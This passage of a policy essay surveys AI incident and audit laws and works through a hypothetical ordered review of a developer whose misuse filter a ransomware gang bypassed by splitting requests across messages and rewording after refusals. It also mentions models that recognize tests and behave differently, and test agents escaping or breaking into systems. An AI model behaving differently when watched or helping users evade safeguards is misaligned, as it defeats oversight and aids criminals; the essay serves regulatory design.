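In November the task force moved toward incentives, urging agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that companies would report more incidents, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relayed a Bloomberg story. Companies may well disclose more if they face less liability. But a regulator without an express power to order a review needs the threat of a lawsuit to negotiate one, so a broad limit on liability would weaken its position.

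### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the bipartisan Great American AI Act, one of several federal proposals from early June listed in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). By the fall, bills on incident reporting and the supervision of advanced models had stalled.

Democrats won large majorities in the November midterms, which improved the prospects for legislation, but overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it would be hard to get that much support for a strong AI law, though he sees some signs of it for mandatory incident reports to Congress. Officials could use those reports to judge when a review might be needed, but they would need another law to order one.

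### The state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law does not let officials order an outside review of a developer.

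The law also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, as GovAI notes. A power to order reviews would have been of little use in that case if it had used the same definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is mainly a disclosure law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she announced that it would create an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. That department has unusual experience with compromised reviewers because it has brought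 cases against bank consultants.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. A failed audit could give the state a reason to demand a deeper review, but the audit requirement does not itself empower the state to order one.

California has two newer laws about reviewers. SB 813 creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as TheWrap reported. These laws could make it easier to find a qualified reviewer at short notice when a regulator orders a review. The regulator could pick from an existing list of auditors who had accepted standards of conduct before any dispute began.

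Certification does not oblige a developer to let anyone in, however. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026, treats that as an open question. It speeds up both laws and gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law. According to Random Lengths News, the order asked them to consider four:

- requiring frontier developers to host a verification organization in their laboratories, where it would conduct regular audits and evaluations;
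- requiring outside verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must already file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verification organization checking continually that it works;
- a broader definition of critical safety incidents that would include a loss of control like the Hugging Face breach.

The on-site verifier would be an embedded evaluator backed by law, so a developer could no longer end the arrangement when it disliked the results. The verifier would still carry out routine audits. The broader definition might do more to prepare for ordered reviews, because officials would learn of events they currently have no right to know about. All four would need legislation.

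The announcement's description of the plan is worrying because it mentioned having independent third parties write developers' safety plans, whereas the detailed list has them verify those plans. If the same organization did both, it would be reviewing its own work, which the NRC's criteria ruled out in 1982.

None of these state laws appears to let an official order a special review of one developer after finding its safety work deficient. A state attorney general could still ask for such a review when settling a lawsuit, much as the FTC could.

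### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain has a similar power, but for online safety rather than AI development. Section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023 lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, obtain a report from a skilled person. Ofcom can do this to examine a possible breach of the Act or, as a precaution, to understand the risk of one.

Ofcom can appoint the skilled person itself or require the company to appoint someone whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays in either case. The company and its current and former staff must help the skilled person. A similar duty in California would have helped Cruise's reviewers reach the witnesses they missed. If the report confirms a breach, Ofcom can order corrections and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

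As passed, the Act regulates services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites. Ofcom said in 2024 that these include some AI products, such as a chatbot that searches many websites or a service where users share chatbots they have made. Ofcom could therefore order a skilled person's report on such a product made by OpenAI or Google.

A report that Ofcom requires under section 104 of the Online Safety Act would have to concern the Act's own duties, which deal mainly with illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom could use this power to ask whether a chatbot shows children material about self-harm, but not whether a model might sabotage its developer's research or why test agents broke into another company. The FCA's older power to require skilled person reports doesn't cover these questions either, because it applies to financial firms.

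### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would go beyond any of the American rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

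Most of these duties would apply to every frontier developer, whether or not it had made a mistake. The power to block training is the part that could support an ordered review, because officials could refuse to let a training run begin until a reviewer had confirmed that the developer had corrected its faults. The EU's power to keep a model off the market comes too late to prevent harm that the model causes during development.

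David Sacks, who had also questioned METR's independence, called the plan "regulatory capture" (an industry bending regulation to its own benefit), according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already has evaluators from Accenture and METR, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a new competitor. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which might show that the concern is sincere, but they all lead established companies that could afford the new duties.

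On the other hand, a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have little reason to offer the government a veto over its own training. Details such as who appointed the evaluators would largely determine whether the law served the public or the incumbents. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if developers could choose the evaluators, as Anthropic chose Accenture, than if a public body chose them.

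### The powers compared

| Authority | Kind of power | Trigger | Who picks the reviewer | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (AI Act) | Evaluation, usable as an ordered review | Insufficient information or a systemic risk | The Commission | Documents, model, code and weights | Required fixes, restriction, withdrawal, recall or fines |
| FTC | Investigation that could lead to an ordered review | Suspected unfair or deceptive conduct | Depends on the order; Facebook proposed and the FTC approved | Documents and testimony | Lawsuit or settlement |
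| Federal task force | Requests for incident reports | An incident | No reviewer | What the company reports | No stated penalty |
| California (SB 53) | Disclosure | Filing duties and critical incidents | No reviewer | Frameworks and reports | Civil penalties |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Disclosure | Filing duties and critical incidents | No reviewer | Frameworks and reports | Fines |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Routine audit | Every year from 2028 | The developer | Evidence of compliance | Possible state enforcement |
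| Ofcom (Online Safety Act) | Ordered or precautionary review of online services | A possible breach or the risk of one | Ofcom, or the company with Ofcom's approval | Help from the company and its current and former staff | Required fixes or fines |

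## Designing an ordered review of an AI safety case

American officials would need a new law to order a review of an AI developer's safety case, but other industries have already worked out most of the terms for such a review. Suppose the law has passed and a regulator is drafting its first order, against a hypothetical developer called Larkfield.

Larkfield runs an AI assistant with a misuse filter meant to block prohibited requests, such as requests for help with ransomware. The filter misses a request if the user gets the help. Larkfield claims in its safety case that the filter misses fewer than 1% of prohibited requests, citing a test in which it missed none of 300. Then a security company discovers that a gang has been writing ransomware with the assistant. According to Larkfield's logs, the gang made 220 prohibited requests in three weeks and got help with 31 of them, or 14%.

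### What 300 clean tests can show

Larkfield did the arithmetic correctly. If a filter misses a share p of requests, the chance that it misses none in n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The bound is therefore 1% after 300 trials without a miss and 0.1% after 3,000. With one miss, Larkfield would have needed about 475 trials to support its claim.

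The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers drew them at random from the requests the filter will face. Larkfield's inference could fail in several ways:

- Near-duplicates. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings each of 30 requests, they may be worth little more than 30 trials, which gives a bound of 10%.
- Unrepresentative prompts. Suppose every test prompt is a single direct question, but a fifth of actual prohibited requests arrive in pieces over several messages. If the filter misses 15% of those, its overall miss rate is at least 3%, even if it catches every direct question.
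- Adaptive users. Someone whose request fails can reword it. At a miss rate of 1%, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. Attackers can do better than this because they learn from each refusal and share the wording that works.
- Test recognition. The model might refuse when it recognizes a test but help a user who asks for the same thing in the middle of a long coding job. More tests of the same kind would only tighten the bound on the wrong number. After 3,000 clean trials, Larkfield would know that the miss rate was below 0.1% in tests and still know little about ordinary use.

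The gang's 14% is a good reason to doubt the claim, although it doesn't estimate the ordinary miss rate, because the gang kept using whatever worked. It also exposes an omission, since Larkfield made no claim about determined attackers.

### The model order

| Clause | What the order requires | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident contradicts a safety claim, or the developer cannot support one. The developer must preserve the evidence immediately. | Train control, where the regulator need not prove an error first |
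| Selection and veto | The regulator appoints the reviewer from a list it has prepared in advance and can veto any team member. The developer may object in writing. | Direct appointments in British finance; objections under the EU's AI Act |
| Conflict test | Nobody reviews their own work. The regulator weighs three years of jobs, fees, shares and family ties. | Diablo Canyon; bank consultants |
| Payment | The developer pays into a fund, and the regulator pays the reviewer a fixed fee that covers the work. | The Gujarat audit trial |
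| Scope | The reviewer looks for the same fault elsewhere and for other faults with the same cause. The regulator approves the samples. | Nuclear inspections; Midland |
| Access | The reviewer sees the model, filter, logs and staff, and lists everything the developer withheld. | The EU's AI Act; train control |
| Communication protocol | The developer and the regulator receive each draft finding at the same time. The reviewer records every comment and resulting change. | Millstone; Midland |
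| Graded findings | The reviewer separates open items from findings and grades findings by their effect on the safety case. | Diablo Canyon |
| Root cause | The developer explains what allowed the error, and the reviewer tests the explanation. | Nuclear inspections |
| Re-checking | The reviewer tests each repair on material the developer has not seen, with a pass mark set in advance. | Diablo Canyon; Gujarat's back-checks |
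| Hold points | The developer may not restore a restricted service or release its next model until the regulator accepts stated results. | Diablo Canyon |
| Publication | The regulator publishes the plan, the findings and the developer's replies, and the reviewer comments on any redactions. | Diablo Canyon; METR's reviews of Anthropic |
| Lifting | The developer meets every clause, and the repairs keep working after the restrictions end. | Bank orders; Millstone |

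The preservation duty in the trigger clause fills a gap in current law. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. GovAI wants incident rules to name the data that developers must preserve. In Larkfield's case, those data would include the conversations, the filter's settings and a working copy of the model as it was during the attack. The Hugging Face investigators could not query the main model they were studying because OpenAI had already encrypted it.

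GovAI would also require reports of near misses. The trigger should not depend on how much damage a failure causes, because the filter would have been just as faulty if Larkfield had caught the gang before it finished any ransomware.

### Finding reviewers without ties

Few people can judge the safeguards on a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

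The order can ban the past ties most likely to affect this review and require disclosure of the others, since banning every tie might leave the regulator with nobody competent to appoint. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. It also bars them from assigning anyone who, in the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the matter under audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Larkfield's order should state both rules, because California's law may not cover the review. The California Legislature's *SB 813* limits the state's definition of an audit to controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law," so a review of whether a safety argument is sound could fall outside it.

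A reviewer's future work for the company matters as well as past work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. The order could bar Larkfield's reviewer from any other work for the company for a year after the review. Employees of Larkfield's competitors, by contrast, might be too harsh as reviewers, or might learn something useful to their own company.

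A team can also include more kinds of expertise than any one firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium when one organization lacks the skills. The regulator could appoint a security company with no AI developers among its clients to lead the review, then add a statistician and two AI specialists who once contracted for other developers. Someone without those ties would check the specialists' judgments. Independent experts are available, since Europe appointed 60 in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A general expert might know little about misuse filters, though.

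### Access without giving away the model

Developers have good reason to worry about outsiders handling their models. A stolen copy could lose them years of investment and give criminals a version without safeguards. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to match each form of access to its risks. Google supported the project, and staff from AI companies took part, but the resulting framework is useful to both sides. It has three levels:

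- Black-box access lets an evaluator send requests to the model and see its answers.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the hidden instructions that shape the model's behavior, or the ability to train it further on new examples.
- White-box access opens the model's weights, design and training data.

Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change the model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could remove its safety training or plant a hidden weakness. Sending requests to the model is among the least dangerous, although a thief could still copy some of its abilities by collecting enough answers.

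Larkfield's reviewer can complete most of the review with little of the riskiest access. Testing the filter requires black-box access, the filter's settings and a sample of conversations with the users' names removed. To investigate whether the model recognizes tests, the reviewer may also need to read some of the model's internal activity while it answers. Neither task requires altering the deployed model. The order can therefore grant each type of access for a stated question and end that access once the reviewer has the answer.

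For the sensitive parts, the reviewer could work in a clean room, a controlled space at Larkfield with computers from which nobody can export data. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists clean rooms, time limits and caps on the rate of access as options. Hurel and colleagues add security screening, hardware keys and passwords that expire automatically. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some of the team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also mention AI-written summaries of documents too sensitive to share, but METR's experience with credulous analysis tools is a reason to use such summaries sparingly.

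Two of the controls in the framework would need changing, because Hurel and colleagues wrote it for private evaluations rather than a regulator's investigation. They recommend recording and reviewing evaluators' sessions, which helps catch theft but could show Larkfield what the reviewer was testing. The regulator should hold the recordings and release them to Larkfield only if there are signs of a leak. Hurel and colleagues also want evaluators to tell the developer about any newly discovered dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. Under the model order, the regulator would get the same message at the same time.

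An assessor can have broad technical access but limited access to staff. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessor's team and choose which employees they meet. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons that include security and intellectual property. Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, so it is hardly a neutral critic, but the terms it describes would be a poor model for an ordered review.

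Larkfield's reviewer would choose whom to interview and could speak to them without a manager or company lawyer present. Employees would receive written permission to share confidential information with the reviewer. The same permission should cover contractors and former employees, whom Cruise's reviewers had trouble reaching. According to CalMatters, a California expert panel has recommended extending the state's whistleblower protections to both groups.

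### One finding, from open item to closure

The reviewer grades findings by what they do to the safety case.

| Grade | Meaning | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A claim is false, or has no adequate support, and the error could allow severe harm | A repair or a safer claim, confirmed by a re-check |
| Moderate | The evidence for a claim is inadequate, but severe harm is unlikely | Better evidence, or a narrower claim |
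| Minor | The error affects no claim | A correction, and a search for patterns among similar errors |

The Diablo Canyon review classified its findings by whether equipment stayed within its limits. A review of an AI safety case also needs a class for claims that might be true but haven't been shown to be.

The seventh concern in the reviewer's log becomes a major finding:

1. In week 3, the reviewer notices that every prompt in Larkfield's test is a single message. This goes into the log as an open item, and Larkfield and the regulator see it at the same time.
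2. In week 4, Larkfield replies in writing that nearly all misuse happens in one message. It has no data to support this, so the item stays open.
3. By week 6, the reviewer has found 600 prohibited requests in a random sample of 120,000 stored conversations. The filter missed 27 of them, or 4.5%, with a 95% margin of roughly 3% to 6.5%. In 21 of the 27, the user had spread the request over several messages. The reviewer records a major finding.
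4. In week 7, the reviewer establishes that the filter reads only the latest message. The root cause is that the people who built the filter also wrote its test, and both reflected their assumption about how users behave.
5. By week 9, the reviewer has found the same fault in Larkfield's filter for biological weapons. Four other tests share the root cause, including one for a monitor that supervises AI agents. Two of the four turn out to be unrepresentative.
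6. In week 11, Larkfield changes both filters to read whole conversations and gives the job of writing tests to a separate team.
7. In week 13, the repaired misuse filter misses nine of 1,000 new prohibited requests. The pass mark was four, so it fails. Most of the misses are in languages other than English.
8. In week 16, after another repair, it misses three of a further 1,000. The upper bound is now about 0.8%, and the filter passes.

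To find the 600 requests, the reviewer used a deliberately oversensitive AI model from another developer to pick out suspicious conversations, and people then decided which ones were prohibited. Searching what the filter had blocked would have left out the requests it missed. The oversensitive model probably missed some too, so 4.5% may be an underestimate.

The pass mark depends on the same reasoning as the rule of 3/n. A filter that misses 1% of requests has about a 3% chance of missing four or fewer in 1,000. But Larkfield could keep repairing and retesting, and such a filter would have about a 14% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The order therefore lowered the pass mark to three for the second attempt, which keeps the chance of passing by luck across both attempts below 5%.

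The new requests also had to be new to Larkfield. When the regulator issued the order, it locked the logs of several randomly chosen weeks so that the company could not adjust the filter to fit them. The reviewer took both re-check samples from those weeks.

Old conversations cannot show how users would respond to the repaired filter, so the reviewer also paid a team of hackers to attack it for two weeks, adapting their attacks after each refusal. They found one method that worked repeatedly. Larkfield blocked it, but nobody could show that there were no others, so Larkfield could no longer rely on the 1% figure for determined attackers. It argued instead that it would detect repeated attempts and suspend the account before the user got much help. The reviewer tested that claim separately, and the regulator closed the finding only after both claims had passed.

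### Delay, and a model that keeps changing

Larkfield might have a new model ready by the end of the sixteen-week review. Major models came out roughly every 110 days, according to figures cited by Gomez and colleagues in 2025.

The hold points should therefore restrict only what the suspected fault makes unsafe. Larkfield can keep the assistant running if it temporarily adds the oversensitive filter, although the filter will also block some legitimate users, such as security researchers. Larkfield cannot remove the filter until the regulator has closed the finding. It also cannot release its next model until the reviewer has examined the other tests affected by the same root cause, since it would use those tests to show that the new model is safe. If the fault had involved agents escaping from a test, the order would also need a hold point on internal use.

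According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the federal agencies' voluntary practices also call for developers to confirm containment before AI agents resume work after an incident. Under the model order, however, the regulator would judge whether developers had done so.

A hold point also differs from an emergency shutdown. California's panel proposed letting the state halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would use the least restrictive measure that would work and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. At Larkfield, the immediate danger might pass as soon as the company banned the gang's accounts, but the filter would still be faulty.

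Larkfield can change the model during the review to fix an urgent problem, provided it keeps a copy of the version under review and reports each change. The reviewer then reruns a short, fixed set of tests on the new version and reopens any finding that the change affects. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about a model's behavior to become outdated quickly, as users find new ways around its safeguards, and assurance about management to last longest. The miss rate the reviewer finds for Larkfield's filter might be out of date in weeks, but the finding that the filter's builders wrote their own test would apply to the next model too.

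### Publication, lifting and responsibility

If the regulator had published the filter's weakness in week 6, it would have shown other criminals the gang's method. It could instead announce a major finding at once and hold back the details until Larkfield had repaired the filter. But the order should set a deadline for publishing the details, or Larkfield could keep them secret by delaying the repair.

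To have the order lifted, Larkfield would need to close every major and moderate finding, submit a revised safety case and show that its repair of the root cause had lasted. Six months after the hold points ended, the reviewer would return to check that the separate team was still writing the tests and that managers had not overruled it. Larkfield would know these conditions from the start, whereas the NRC did not tell the utility at Midland how it would judge whether its confidence had returned.

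A favorable review could also encourage people to treat the reviewer as responsible for the system's safety. SB 813 may make this more likely. Mondaq explains that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome. A company could therefore buy an audit partly as a legal defense. The model order keeps the roles separate. Larkfield designs the repairs, and a senior executive signs the revised safety case. The reviewer reports on whether the argument holds but does not approve the product. The regulator then gives written reasons for lifting the order, so it cannot simply point to the reviewer's report if something goes wrong.

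### Who should carry out the review?

The model order has the regulator appoint the reviewer, but there are serious arguments for other arrangements.

Larkfield could propose a reviewer, subject to the regulator's veto. The company knows which specialists understand systems like its own and could hire them within days. The regulator would need fewer experts of its own, and Larkfield could not complain that officials had picked someone hostile. This arrangement can also produce tough reviews. At Millstone, engineering firms proposed by the utility filed hundreds of discrepancy reports. But the regulator could only reject the names it receives, so Larkfield could avoid the strictest firm in the field by not proposing it.

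A reviewer appointed by the regulator has less to fear from criticizing the company. That matters especially for a safety argument, where a second opinion often cannot prove that the first reviewer was too lenient. CalMatters reported that California's panel recommended the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors. But the regulator may choose badly if it knows less about the technology than Larkfield does. It may also prefer someone likely to confirm its suspicions, and Larkfield's right to object gives some protection against that. If the regulator accepted the faulty safety case, it may prefer someone likely to overlook the regulator's mistakes, and publishing the reviewer's full findings gives some protection against this.

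Licensed private verifiers would be ready before any dispute began. The same panel wants California to license them and revoke the license of any that lose their independence or expertise. A regulator with this power can punish a lenient reviewer directly, which the OCC found hard to do with bank consultants. The verifiers would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. BSA, a software industry group, had objected that SB 813's system for approving verifiers was premature because California did not generally require private AI audits. The panel would address this by making independent testing mandatory throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). None of this is law yet, but Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan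 to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on December 7 and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to act. Licensing alone would not remove the pressure on verifiers to please developers, who could still choose among the licensed firms.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, want Congress to create a public investigating agency. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. As Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported, the agency would:

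- open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and keep it to the incident;
- compel documents and testimony;
- have the staff and resources to examine the AI systems involved;
- bring in outside experts such as METR;
- have priority over other agencies, to avoid duplicate investigations.

The law could also protect some confidential information. Arnold and Llerena's best argument is the Hugging Face breach, since as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had OpenAI's consent. A public agency could have set its own dates and questions. If it was separate from the regulator, it could also criticize the regulator, as the NTSB did in March 2026 after two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. The NTSB found problems both in how Ford had implemented the technology and in the federal rules (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed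 to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*).

The idea has support elsewhere. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued earlier for an investigative safety board in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. The Aspen Policy Academy has proposed an investigation process for state governments, designed for Utah, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*.

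The Ford case also shows why such an agency could not replace an ordered review. The NTSB announced its findings about two years after the crashes, and an AI developer might release six or seven major models in that time. It then made recommendations, which Ford said it would take "under serious consideration." The NTSB cannot order a company to carry out its recommendations, or keep a product off the road until the company does.

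An investigation confined to the incident might also miss much of what the reviewer found at Larkfield. It would explain how the gang got past the misuse filter, but might not examine the biological weapons filter, which was not involved in the incident. If Congress created the agency, the agency could establish what had happened and pass its evidence to the regulator's reviewer, who would check the repairs and the rest of the safety case.
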